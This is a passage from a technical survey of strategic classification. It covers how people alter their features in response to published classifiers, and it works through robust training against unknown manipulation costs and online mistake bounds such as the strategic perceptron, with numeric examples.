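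Both classifiers have zero strategic error, but the average strategic hinge loss is zero at b = -1.79 and 0.49 at b = -0.8. The loss is higher at b = -0.8 because the negative person is close to being able to move. Minimising the strategic hinge loss therefore leaves a larger margin on the negative side, which places a greater burden on the positive person. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also note the limitation that another classifier might be about as accurate and burden people less.

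Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, give some evidence that the trade-off can be mild. In an experiment on spam data, the accuracy of a classifier that ignored movement fell from 81% to about 54%, close to chance, once simulated users could respond. A classifier that anticipated these responses reached about 80% for a range of moving costs. They also found mild regularisation improved all their measures of social outcomes, with little or no loss of accuracy.

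## When the cost of moving is unknown

Lowering the constant by k requires knowing k, which depends on what it costs people to change each feature. A bank can seldom measure this before it publishes a classifier. In most research on unknown costs, the learner can deploy a classifier, watch how people respond and then revise it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study the one-shot problem, in which the learner must commit to a single classifier. They give financial regulation, educational testing and epidemic vaccination as areas where repeated trials may be infeasible, unethical or too slow.

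This model still assumes that people respond rationally, but the learner is uncertain about the norm that measures the cost of moving. The learner knows only a range for each feature's unit cost. The dual norm divides each weight by the unit cost of its feature, so a range of unit costs gives a range of possible shifts for any given classifier.

### What a wrong guess can cost

For any two different sets of unit costs, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld build a population on which no linear classifier is perfect under both. For some weights w, the two sets give different shifts, k₁ and k₂, where k₁ is the larger. The positive cases lie on the plane w·x = s and the negative cases on the parallel plane w·x = -s, where 2s is less than k₁ - k₂. The cases cover both planes, so a perfect classifier must have a boundary parallel to them, and only its constant can vary. With weights w, the constant has to lie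 between -k₁ - s and -k₁ + s if the shift is k₁, and between -k₂ - s and -k₂ + s if it is k₂. These ranges do not overlap, so no constant works for both shifts.

Let a share ε of the population be positive. A classifier that is perfect for the larger shift asks too much of people when the shift is really k₂. None of the positive cases can reach the boundary, and the error is ε. A classifier that is perfect for the smaller shift is too lenient when the shift is really k₁. Every negative case gets in, and the error is 1 - ε. (The printed theorem names the wrong cost in its second half, but the proof is correct.)

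For example, let w = (3, 4), with Euclidean distance. A bank believes that r = 0.2, so that k = 1, but people can really move 0.22, so that k = 1.1. The positive cases, 10% of the population, lie on the line w·x = 0.04, and the negative cases lie on the line w·x = -0.04. The bank chooses b = -1, which would classify everyone correctly if r were 0.2. But the negative cases score -1.04 and can all reach the boundary, so the error is 90%. If the bank instead believed that r = 0.22 when it was really 0.2, it would choose b = -1.1, and the error would be 10% because no positive case could reach the boundary.

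The two lines are only 0.016 apart, less than the 0.02 by which the bank misjudged the budget. If the gap were wider than the misjudgment, a single constant would work for both budgets. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every population, but a small mistake about costs may be harmless for a particular population. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, prove a more reassuring result for a model in which a graph lists which inputs people can turn into which others. A small change in the graph makes only a small change in what they learn. The two results are compatible because Lechner and Urner measure changes with a tool from transfer learning rather than by comparing cost matrices.

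Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse a more ordinary population, with two equally common groups whose inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best strategic classifier has the same weights as the best ordinary one and a threshold higher by k, so a learner with the wrong cost gets the weights right and the threshold wrong. Let m be the distance from each group's mean to the midpoint between them, and let e be the error in the shift, converted into a distance. The loss of accuracy is

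Φ(m/σ) - ½[Φ((m - e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The table gives some values for m = 2σ, where the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

| Misjudged shift, e | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.05 points |
| 0.5σ | 1.4 points |
| σ | 5.7 points |
| 2σ | 22.7 points |
| 3σ | 39.8 points |

Small mistakes add little classification error here, because the added error grows roughly with the square of e. When the groups are far apart, the error stays low until e is large, then rises steeply. With m = 10σ, a misjudgment of 8σ adds 1.1 percentage points, one of 10σ adds 25 and one of 12σ adds 49.

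Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld nevertheless consider small estimation errors dangerous, because the shift depends on the inverse of the unit costs. Suppose w = (3, 4), r = 0.2, and the first feature has a unit cost of 1. If the second feature's unit cost is 0.1 and the bank thinks it is 0.2, the bank estimates a shift of 4.04 when the true shift is 8.02. If that unit cost is 10 and the bank thinks it is 20, the bank estimates a shift of 0.601 when the true shift is 0.605. Only the features with low unit costs need accurate cost estimates. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) adds that, for predictors judged by squared error, mistakes about a feature's cost do no harm if a fixed predictor leaves the feature out.

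In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's plots, the loss of accuracy approaches 50 points as the number of features grows, even when the relative errors in the costs are small. This requires a small percentage of the shift to be as large as m, so people must be able to move many times the distance between the groups.

### Why cheap movement is not a safe assumption

Overstating the budget is safe against an adversary but not with applicants, because some of their moves correct the classifier's mistakes. A bank that assumes applicants can move easily sets a high threshold and relies on qualified people to move up to it. If moving is hard, they can't reach it. In the example with two lines, this mistake led to an error of only 10% because only 10% of the population was positive, but with 90% positive cases the error would be 90%.

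The same asymmetry appears in the loss. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, replace the dual norm with a larger quantity that is easier to optimise. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the strategic hinge loss for negative cases and a lower bound for positive ones. They consider this suitable where accepting an unqualified person does more harm than rejecting a qualified one. But the average loss over all cases is no longer an upper bound on the strategic error. The replacement can also be much larger than the dual norm. For Euclidean distance with d features, it is √d times the largest absolute weight, which is ten times the dual norm if only one of 100 weights is nonzero.

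### Training against the worst plausible cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to choose a set C of plausible costs and look for the classifier whose worst result over the set is best:

minimise over w and b: the largest average strategic hinge loss under any cost in C.

The inner problem is to find the worst cost for a given classifier. A cost matrix affects the loss only through the shift k, so it is enough to search over k, between its value when every feature's cost is at its maximum and its value when every feature's cost is at its minimum. As k grows, the loss of a positive case falls to zero at k = 1 - f(x) and stays there. The loss of a negative case is zero until k = -1 - f(x), then rises. The average loss is therefore made of straight pieces that meet at these breakpoints. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints, moves through them in order while updating the average, and keeps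 the largest value. For n cases with d features, it takes O(nd + n log n) steps.

The sorting is unnecessary because the average loss is convex in k, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. As k increases past each breakpoint, either a positive case stops lowering the average or a negative case starts raising it, so the slope never decreases. In the running example, the weights (6, 8) with b = -2 give the people at (0.1, 0.05) and (-0.1, -0.05) scores of -1 and -3. If the budget lies between 0.15 and 0.25, k lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The average loss is zero at k = 2 and rises to 0.25 at both ends.

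The outer problem is to improve the classifier. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst cost for the current weights, computes a subgradient (a slope that is also defined at kinks) of the loss under that cost, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. After T steps, it returns the weights with the lowest worst-case training loss. Danskin's theorem justifies using only the worst cost, provided the loss under each cost is convex in the weights. Adding the dual-norm penalty λk for each cost, with λ at least as large as the share p of positive labels, makes the loss convex.

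Raising k by a small amount lowers the average loss by at most p times that amount, while this penalty rises by λ times that amount. When λ is at least p, the total never falls as k grows, so the lowest cost in the set is always a worst case. The learner then doesn't need to search over costs and could train against the lowest one with the penalty added.

The penalty makes up for the missing protection of positive cases, which distinguishes this approach from the similar guess that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn against. If the true shift is smaller than the largest one, the average strategic hinge loss rises by at most p times the difference, and the penalised objective already accounts for that increase. Its value is therefore an upper bound on the strategic error under every cost in the set.

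For data sets too large to process in full at every step, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give a second algorithm that works with small random batches. It keeps a grid of candidate costs and shifts weight towards those with the highest loss. Because the worst case is always at an end of the range, a grid containing only the lowest and highest costs would give the same objective.

### What the guarantee covers

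For the first algorithm, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that with probability at least 1 - δ,

worst-case strategic error ≤ lowest worst-case hinge risk + a term of order LB/√T + (X + r)(B + √ln(1/δ))/√n.

B, X, n and δ mean the same as in the bound for a known cost, and L limits how steeply the loss can change. The last two terms shrink as the algorithm takes more steps and sees more data. The hinge risk on the right is a property of the population, so more steps or data won't reduce it.

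The theorem compares the classifier's error with the lowest hinge risk, not with the lowest error a linear classifier can achieve. In the four-point example, suppose everybody can move exactly 0.01 and the learner knows this, so C contains a single cost. With λ = 1/2, the lowest penalised hinge risk is 0.995. The classifier that attains it still has an error of 90%, while the best linear classifier has an error of 10%.

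The penalty weakens the comparison further because the minimum on the right-hand side includes it. In the running example, with a budget between 0.15 and 0.25, some classifiers have zero strategic hinge loss for every possible budget. But the penalised objective is the same as for a known budget of 0.25, and its lowest value was 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the error is at most 1 plus a further term.

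An error guarantee of 1 or more is vacuous, and one above the smaller of p and 1 - p is hardly better, since a constant classifier achieves that error without using any features. The additional terms, which the appendix gives with explicit constants, can push the bound this high on their own. With X = 1, B = 5, r = 0.2, δ = 0.05, λ = 1/2 and Euclidean distance, they add about 0.41 for 10,000 training cases and 10,000 steps, so even a hinge risk of zero would guarantee only an error below about 41%. The proof also needs a small repair, because one step applies Hoeffding's inequality, which covers one cost at a time, to the worst of all costs. Only the two ends of the cost range matter, so applying the inequality once at each end is enough, and the constant hardly changes.

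A direct test on fresh, unmoved cases is again more informative. The learner counts the positive cases that score too low to reach the boundary under the smallest shift and the negative cases that could reach it under the largest. Apart from sampling error, their share of all test cases is an upper bound on the strategic error under any cost in the set.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld say that their guarantee does not cover a true cost outside the set, but they conjecture that it would degrade gracefully under suitable smoothness assumptions. For a bound based on the hinge loss, the slopes above imply that the average loss rises by at most (1 - p)Δ if the true shift exceeds the largest plausible one by Δ, and by at most pΔ if it falls below the smallest by Δ. The classification error can still jump, as in the example with two lines.

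### An unknown budget as a smaller adversary

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do not relate their problem to adversarial training, but a short derivation does. Suppose the learner knows the norm, and each person's budget ρ may lie anywhere between r₁ and r₂. Let r₀ be the midpoint of this range and h = (r₂ - r₁)/2 half its width. As with a known budget, absorb the midpoint into the constant by writing b' = b + r₀‖w‖*. A person's strategic hinge loss becomes

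max{0, 1 - y(w·x + b' + (ρ - r₀)‖w‖*)}.

For a positive case, the worst budget is the smallest, r₁, which lowers the score by h‖w‖*. For a negative case, it is the largest, r₂, which raises the score by the same amount. Both shifts count against the correct label, so the worst loss is

max{0, 1 - y(w·x + b') + h‖w‖*}.

This is the adversarial hinge loss with budget h. Except at ties, the same substitution turns the worst-case strategic error into the adversarial error with budget h. One can therefore train an ordinary adversarial classifier with budget h, half the width of the range, and then lower its constant by r₀‖w‖*.

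In the running example, a budget between 0.15 and 0.25 gives h = 0.05. The weights (12, 16) with b' = 0 have zero adversarial hinge loss at this h. Their dual norm is 20, so the strategic classifier has b = -4. The positive person scores -2 and can raise the score by at least 3. The negative person scores -6 and can raise it by at most 5. Both therefore get the right decision for any budgets in this range. No penalty was needed, because the adversarial hinge loss is convex in w and b'.

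Someone who does not move is like someone with a budget of zero. A learner who knows that applicants want a yes and can move at most r, but not whether they will move, therefore faces an adversary with budget r/2. In the running example, where r = 0.2, an adversary with the full budget causes an error of at least 1/2 for any classifier. Against a budget of 0.1, a classifier can get both points right, because they are 0.224 apart. In general, a linear classifier can be right about everyone only if the range of budgets is narrower than the gap between the groups. The two lines in the earlier example were too close together for this.

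The inconsistency of convex losses under adversarial shift carries over too, so minimising this loss need not minimise the worst-case error.

Letting each person have a different budget is more pessimistic than Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's objective, in which one unknown cost applies to everybody. For the weights (6, 8) with b = -2, the worst average loss is 0.25 if the two people share a budget and 0.5 if their budgets can differ. In the Gaussian population with m = 2σ, suppose the distance people can move is between 0 and 2σ, and the learner plans for σ. The error is at most 8.0% if everyone shares a budget, but it can reach 15.9% if budgets can differ. With a shared budget, planning for σ risks losing 5.7 points of accuracy, while planning for either end of the range risks losing 22.7.

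The shared-budget problem is also convex in w and b'. The hinge loss is jointly convex in the weights, the constant and the shift. At the midpoint between two weight vectors, the range of possible shifts is no wider than the average of the ranges at the two vectors, so the worst loss there is at most the average of the two worst losses.

The argument requires the uncertainty to be about the overall budget. If the relative costs of the features are uncertain, the width of the range is the difference between two norms, which need not be convex. For example, suppose a unit of the first feature costs 1 and a unit of the second costs between 0.1 and 1. With w₂ fixed at 1, the width is proportional to √(w₁² + 100) - √(w₁² + 1), which has a peak at w₁ = 0, so it is not convex. The dual-norm penalty still gives a convex problem, but with the drawbacks described above.

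### Finding a plausible range

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, show one way to measure costs before deployment. In the first phase of their experiment in Kenya, they randomly assigned participants to simple rules that paid for particular kinds of phone use, such as making calls or receiving texts. The researchers used the resulting changes in behaviour to estimate how costly each kind was to alter. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and the average length of a call was easier to manipulate than the variation in length. Costs also differed substantially between people, mostly for reasons the researchers could not observe, which favours modelling a range of budgets rather than a single shared one. In this version of the study, revealing the decision rule reduced the predictive performance of rules trained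 with the estimated costs by 6% on average, compared with 17% for standard rules.

An imperfect estimate can still be useful. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) study the wider class of problems in which deploying a predictor changes the data it is later applied to. They show that using a wrong model of the response can be far better than using none, as long as the model is not too wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) take the robust approach to the same class of problems, guarding against responses that differ from the assumed ones.

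The classifier itself may also change costs. When colleges stop requiring a test, demand for test preparation falls and its price may fall too, while other ways of improving an application become more expensive. Alhanouti and colleagues model this in two stages. In the first, the cost is known, but the choice of classifier influences the range of costs that later applicants may face. The second classifier is chosen once the new cost is known. They simulated admissions using real statistics on test scores and extracurricular activities. Their method made slightly more mistakes in the first stage than one that didn't account for the classifier's influence on costs (26.8 per 100 applicants against 25.9), but far fewer in the second (7.4 against 23.7).

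Both methods knew the realised costs in the second stage, so the improvement came mainly from raising the cost of manipulation. Qualified applicants bore some of that cost. Over the two stages, 23.7 of them per 100 applicants altered their features, compared with 11.0 under the other method. The size of the improvement depends on the formula assumed to link weights to later costs. Under that formula, halving all the weights raises later costs without changing any decisions, so some of the improvement could come from the scale of the weights unless a constraint fixes that scale.

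### Uncertainty about what people want

So far we have assumed that people want a positive decision. If their goal is unknown, the worst case is that everyone wants to be misclassified, which gives the adversarial hinge loss with the full budget. With two labels, there are few intermediate cases between knowing the goal and assuming the worst.

When there are many labels, an attacker may benefit from some mistakes and not others. Someone who tampers with a road sign may gain from having "stop" read as "yield" but not from having one turning sign mistaken for another. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes an opponent by a table that lists, for each true label, the wrong labels the opponent gains from causing. The learner chooses a set of plausible tables and trains against the worst opponent in that set. This is adversarial training if the set contains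 every table, and ordinary training if it contains only the table that lists no wrong labels. For sets in between, the lowest achievable error lies between those of adversarial and ordinary training, provided no opponent benefits from a correct prediction.

They train neural networks, so they use a search instead of a formula. The simulated attacker repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the predicted probability of whichever useful label is easiest to reach. It therefore keeps adjusting the image after the decision has changed, unlike a loan applicant, who stops once approved.

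The experiments on the CIFAR-10 photographs involved two kinds of opponent. One wants mistakes within a category, such as a dog classified as a cat, and the other wants mistakes across categories, such as a dog classified as a truck. The table shows the accuracy of one network design, ResNet18.

| Training | Unaltered images | Within-category opponent | Across-category opponent | Full adversary |
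|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against within-category opponents | 78.9% | 52.5% | not reported | 40.7% |
| Against across-category opponents | 85.1% | not reported | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Against a full adversary | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Knowing that the opponent wants mistakes across categories raises accuracy over adversarial training by 6.0 points under attack and 5.3 points on unaltered images. Knowing that the opponent wants mistakes within a category raises accuracy by only 2.9 points under attack and slightly lowers it on unaltered images. Ordinary adversarial attacks already tend to stay within a category, so this knowledge rules out fewer relevant attacks.

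A wrong belief about the opponent's goal can lower accuracy more than a correct one raises it. Against a full adversary, the network trained for across-category opponents is 12.1 points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. If a full adversary is the only alternative, the narrower training gives higher expected accuracy under attack when the learner is at least about 67% sure of the opponent's goal. For within-category opponents, the threshold is about 62%. A stronger attack could change these figures.

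Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried hedging by training mostly against the expected opponent and occasionally against others. They tested this with opponents who want one particular wrong label for each true label. More hedging reduced both the damage from guessing the opponent wrong and the gain from guessing right. Against the worst of these opponents, even full hedging, which treats them all as equally likely, protected less well than adversarial training.

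## Mistake bounds when people arrive one at a time

A learner with only one attempt has to plan for every plausible cost of moving. Many lenders and schools instead decide case by case and can revise their rule as they go. In each round of the online problem, the learner announces a classifier, a person responds to it, and the learner classifies them using the features they present, then sees the true label. The learner can change the classifier between rounds and aims to make few mistakes over T rounds.

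The theorems usually allow people to arrive in any order, so there need not be a population to average over. They bound the learner's mistakes in terms of the total hinge loss of a comparator, a fixed classifier chosen in hindsight. If people arrive independently from one population, the expected share of mistakes equals the expected average strategic error of the announced classifiers, so a mistake bound also bounds that average error.

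### The perceptron when nobody moves

The perceptron, which Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts with w = 0 and b = 0. It leaves the weights unchanged after a correct decision and replaces w with w + yx after a mistake. The update after a mistake is a gradient step on the hinge loss, because the margin is then zero or less and the hinge loss has a constant slope in that range.

Let u be the comparator's weights, L its total hinge loss and R the greatest length of any input. Each mistake adds y u·x to w·u, which is at least 1 minus the comparator's loss on that case. After M mistakes, w·u is therefore at least M - L. Each mistake also adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because w and yx never point in similar directions when the decision is wrong. The length of w is then at most R√M, and since w·u is at most ‖w‖‖u‖,

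M - L ≤ R‖u‖√M, which implies M ≤ R²‖u‖² + 2L.

If L = 0, the comparator's boundary is at least 1/‖u‖ from every input, and the number of mistakes is at most R²‖u‖², however many people arrive. In the running example, u = (8, 4) gives R‖u‖ = 1, so the perceptron makes at most one mistake.

### Why movement breaks it

Now let the two people in the running example move a distance of up to 0.2. At w = 0 the perceptron accepts everyone, so nobody moves. When the negative person at (-0.1, -0.05) arrives, the perceptron wrongly accepts them and updates its weights to (0.1, 0.05). The next time that person arrives, they move to the origin, which is on the boundary, and are wrongly accepted again. This time the update subtracts (0, 0), so the weights don't change and the perceptron will make the same mistake every time this person returns.

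The weights can also cycle forever. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with r = 0.5 and three people: A at (-1, 0) and C at (-0.5, -1), who are negative, and B at (0, -1), who is positive. A arrives first, and after the mistake the weights are (1, 0). These weights accept B, but C can move to B's position, (0, -1), and be wrongly accepted. The perceptron then subtracts that point, which changes the weights to (1, 1) and leaves B too far from the boundary to move. It rejects B, adds (0, -1) and returns to (1, 0). If B and C keep arriving in turn, the mistakes never end, although the weights (1, 0.5) would classify all three people correctly. Ahmadi and colleagues show that letting the perceptron learn a constant b does not prevent such cycles.

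### The strategic perceptron

Ahmadi and colleagues repair the algorithm for Euclidean distance, a known budget r and data that some boundary through the origin separates. Their version accepts everyone until its first mistake, and subtracts that person's features, which are genuine because nobody had a reason to move. From then on it does three things in each round:

1. It accepts a person only if w·x′ is at least r‖w‖, where x′ is the input after the response. People whose true features satisfy w·x ≥ 0 can reach this raised threshold, and nobody else can.
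2. If it wrongly accepts someone who is exactly on the boundary, it replaces x′ with x′ - r w/‖w‖, which pulls the person back by the full budget. In all other cases it keeps x′.
3. After a mistake, it adds y times the resulting point to the weights.

The learner cannot tell how far a person on the boundary has moved, or whether they moved at all. Pulling a negative person back too far does no harm as long as w·u is not negative, because it only takes them deeper into the comparator's negative side. An induction shows that w·u stays non-negative on separable data. The comparator therefore has zero hinge loss on the substitute points too, and the perceptron argument goes through with inputs of length up to R + r. The number of mistakes is at most

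(R + r)²‖u‖².

For A, B and C, the smallest suitable u is (4, -1), and the bound is 44 mistakes, compared with 21 if nobody could move. The strategic perceptron makes only one mistake, on A, provided that B moves when it is indifferent between moving and staying, as Ahmadi and colleagues assume.

Repeated rounds also let the learner discover an unknown budget, which a one-shot learner cannot do. If its guess is too high, someone may appear just short of the threshold, when anyone with that budget would have crossed it. If the guess is much too low, the number of mistakes eventually exceeds the bound. Ahmadi and colleagues use these two signals in a binary search, which multiplies the bound by roughly log(R‖u‖).

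The repair depends on people moving in a direction that the comparator also counts as an improvement. This can fail for other norms, or when the boundary need not pass through the origin. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, use the hinge loss to measure the effect. Let γ be the comparator's distance from the nearest input, and scale its weights so that this distance corresponds to a margin of 1. A correction of length r in an unhelpful direction then lowers a margin by at most r/γ, so the comparator's hinge loss on the substitute points is at most r/γ per mistake. If r is less than γ, the number of mistakes still has a finite bound, proportional to 1/(γ - r)². If r is larger, Shen and colleagues give examples in which the learner never stops making mistakes. They also show that if the comparator's weights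 are all non-negative, keeping the learner's weights non-negative restores a finite bound for any positive γ and a wide range of norms.

### Which points the hinge loss should count

When no linear classifier separates the data, the same argument bounds the strategic perceptron's mistakes by (R + r)²‖u‖² plus twice the comparator's hinge loss on the substitute points. Ahmadi and colleagues mention this extension but do not state a theorem, and Shen and colleagues prove a version that allows a constant.

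This bound has a serious weakness, because the substitute points depend on the classifiers that the learner itself announced. A learner that has gone wrong can create points on which every comparator does badly, and the bound then excuses its mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with r = 5. A negative person at (4, 3) arrives once, which makes the weights (-4, -3), and then four people arrive over and over:

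| Weights | True features | Label | Decision | Point used in the update | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (-4, -3) | (-1, -7) | -1 | yes | (3, -4) | (-7, 1) |
| (-7, 1) | (3, 2) | +1 | no | (3, 2) | (-4, 3) |
| (-4, 3) | (-1, 7) | -1 | yes | (3, 4) | (-7, -1) |
| (-7, -1) | (3, -2) | +1 | no | (3, -2) | (-4, -3) |

Every decision is wrong, and the cycle repeats after the last row. The comparator u = (1, 0) is wrong only about the person at (4, 3), and its hinge loss on the true features totals 5, however long the sequence. But that one person turned the learner's weights away from u, so pulling negative people back moves them towards the comparator's positive side. In the fifth column, the two positive points and the two negative points have the same average, (3, 0). The four margins of any linear classifier on these points therefore add up to zero, so its hinge loss is at least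 4 per cycle, and the bound allows a mistake in every round.

A bound based on the original features would rule this out, because the learner cannot influence them. The comparator's hinge loss on those features also equals the strategic hinge loss of the same classifier with its threshold raised by r‖u‖.

### Accepting everyone at random moments

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, obtain such a bound by sometimes accepting everyone. Their algorithm divides the T rounds into K equal blocks and picks one round at random in each. In that round it announces that it will accept anybody, so the person has no reason to move and the learner sees their true features. In the rest of the block it uses fixed weights with the threshold raised by r‖w‖. At the end of the block, it gives the one genuine example to an ordinary perceptron. (The printed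 pseudocode updates when accepting everyone was the wrong decision, but the proof needs an update when the current weights misclassify the example.)

The accept-everyone rounds cause at most K mistakes. In the other rounds, the raised threshold reproduces the decisions that the unraised one would have made on the true features. The randomly chosen example is therefore a fair sample of how often the current weights are wrong in that block. The perceptron makes at most R²‖u‖² + 2L′ mistakes on the K samples, where L′ is the comparator's hinge loss on them. Each sample stands for T/K rounds, so multiplying by T/K gives

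expected mistakes ≤ K + (T/K)R²‖u‖² + 2L.

The choice K = R‖u‖√T makes the first two terms equal, and the bound becomes

2L + 2R‖u‖√T.

With R‖u‖ = 5 and T = 10,000, there are 500 blocks of 20 rounds, and the second term is 1,000 mistakes, or 10% of rounds. That share falls to 1% for a million rounds but is 100% for 100 rounds. In the repeating-cycle example, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 1,424 mistakes, while the strategic perceptron makes 10,000.

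The other term, 2L, does not shrink relative to T if the comparator keeps incurring losses. With an average hinge loss of 0.3, this term alone allows mistakes in 60% of rounds. In the four-point example, no linear classifier has an average hinge loss below 0.99, so the bound is useless even though one such classifier is wrong only 10% of the time.

The theorem assumes a known Euclidean budget, a comparator through the origin, and a sequence of people fixed in advance. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang remark that a similar bound is possible when the sequence reacts to the learner. The learner also needs a value for R‖u‖ before the first round to set K.

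The algorithm learns only from people it has accepted, which is a practical advantage because a bank seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The strategic perceptron, by contrast, must be told when it has wrongly rejected someone. The drawback of the algorithm is that the bank must make 500 loans without any screening.

The person must also know, before deciding whether to move, that the accept-everyone rule applies. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show how much this timing matters in a related model, where a graph lists the permitted moves. If people respond before the learner draws a classifier at random, the learner's excess mistakes over the best fixed classifier can grow in proportion to T. If people see the drawn classifier first, an algorithm can keep the excess to order T^(2/3) for a sequence fixed in advance. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study random rules further in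 *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*.

### When only negative people move

Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, assume that only people with a negative label change their features, because a spam filter that works only if honest senders also doctor their messages is undesirable. The cost of changing features may differ from person to person, and the learner knows neither these costs nor anyone's original features.

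People in this model do not stop at the boundary. They maximise their score minus the cost of moving, whatever the decision. If moving by δ costs c‖δ‖² in Euclidean distance, the best move is w/(2c), which raises the score by ‖w‖²/(2c). With b = 0, the hinge loss of a negative person after moving is

max{0, 1 + w·x + ‖w‖²/(2c)},

which is convex in w. Positive people stay put and have the ordinary hinge loss, so the whole objective is convex. Dong and colleagues prove this for any cost that depends only on the move, is positive for every actual move, is convex, and grows by a factor of t^p when the move is t times as long, for some p above 1. With p = 1, cost and score would both grow in proportion to distance, so anyone who gained from moving at all would want to move infinitely far.

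Under this assumption, the strategic hinge loss is also convex in the all-or-nothing model. It was non-convex only for people with positive labels, and these people no longer move, so their loss is the ordinary hinge loss.

Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed classifier, where each loss is measured after people respond to the classifier in question. Their algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. Since the hinge loss after moving is at least 1 at every mistake, the number of mistakes is at most the best fixed classifier's total loss plus the regret. Learning is slower when more people move, because the learner can tell from a positive person's features how the loss would change with the weights, but for someone who has moved it sees only the loss at the weights it announced.

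### Bounding how many people move

Shen and colleagues show that the strategic perceptron can stop making mistakes and still force qualified people to move forever, because it stops updating once its decisions are right. They propose an algorithm that stores a substitute point for every person, not only those it misclassifies. In each round it finds the boundary farthest from the stored points, then raises the threshold by k.

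Every mistake cuts the distance the new algorithm can achieve by at least a fixed factor. On separable data this distance never falls below γ, now the greatest distance that any linear boundary can keep from all the true inputs, so the number of mistakes is finite. For Euclidean costs, the mistake bound is at worst a logarithmic factor larger than the strategic perceptron's. In experiments with real lending data and artificial data, the new algorithm generally made fewer mistakes than the strategic perceptron.

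If γ is greater than r, only finitely many people move. If people also arrive independently from a fixed population, the classifier converges to the one with the widest margin on the true features, and every qualified person is then above the raised threshold without moving. If γ is less than r, even the widest-margin classifier, with its threshold raised by k, requires some qualified people to move. In the running example γ is 0.112, so nobody has to move when r = 0.05, but the positive person has to move 0.088 when r = 0.2. A slightly lower threshold would accept the positive person without a move and still keep the negative person out, because the two are 0.224 apart, which is more than the budget.

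## Hidden classifiers, changing labels and nonlinear models

The strategic hinge loss adds the same shift k to everyone's score. This works if people know the classifier, if changing their features doesn't change their labels, and if the decision boundary is linear. If any of these assumptions fails, the loss needs a different correction, and the upper bound on the error needs a new proof.

### When people misjudge the classifier

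For people with label +1, the upper bound assumes that they move whenever moving benefits them, and it can fail if they are slightly wrong about the classifier. In the running example with w = (3, 4), b = -1 and r = 0.2, the positive person needs to move 0.1 to get a loan. If they believe that b is -0.9, they move only 0.08 and the bank rejects them, so their classification error is 1 but their strategic hinge loss is only 0.5. For people with label -1, the bound holds whatever they believe.

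Levanon and Rosenfeld include such mistakes in their general model of responses, for example those made by people who estimate the classifier from samples of its decisions. But they assume the learner knows during training what information each person acts on. They note that without this knowledge, errors in predicting the responses can make learning fail completely.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* avoids the problem by assuming that people are cautious. The learner publishes a set of possible classifiers that includes the true one, as when an employer announces that the interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. People move only if a point that every possible classifier accepts is within their reach, so anyone who moves is certain to be accepted.

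In the simplest case, only the constant is hidden. Suppose the bank announces a range for b whose lowest value is b₀. People then aim for the strictest possible boundary, w·x + b₀ = 0, and the shift in the true score falls from k to

k - (b - b₀),

or to zero if this is negative. The strategic hinge loss with the smaller shift is still an upper bound on the error. With w = (3, 4), a true b of 0 and a range from -0.6 to 0, the shift is 0.4. The negative person would have to move 0.22 to be sure of a loan, so stays put, and the strategic error falls from 1/2 to 0. The positive person would have got the loan anyway but cannot be sure of it, and so moves 0.02 for nothing.

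A public classifier with b = -0.6 would produce the same decisions, so hiding the constant cannot raise the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach.

### A shift that depends on the input

Hiding the weights has a larger effect. The points that several linear classifiers all accept form a region with corners, and people with negative true scores are accepted if they are within r of it. The boundary between people who end up accepted and rejected is then nonlinear, although the true classifier is linear.

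The ambiguous strategic hinge loss replaces k with a shift k(x) that depends on the person's input:

max{0, 1 - y(f(x) + k(x))}.

The line through x parallel to w crosses the bent boundary at some point z. The shift k(x) is -f(z), the amount by which the true score at z falls below zero. The printed formula has the wrong sign on b. With a single public classifier, every crossing has a score of -k, and the loss is the ordinary strategic hinge loss.

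The paper requires the weights of every possible classifier to point within 90° of the true weights, w. Moving in the direction of w then raises every possible score, so it can never turn an eventual yes into a no. People therefore get a yes exactly when f(x) + k(x) is zero or more. Every wrong decision has a loss of at least 1, so the upper bound still holds.

This argument needs the exact bent boundary, which has rounded corners and is hard to use in training. The paper instead uses a simpler boundary with pointed corners, counting people as accepted if they could reach the boundary of each possible classifier separately. This may include someone who cannot reach any point that satisfies all the classifiers at once.

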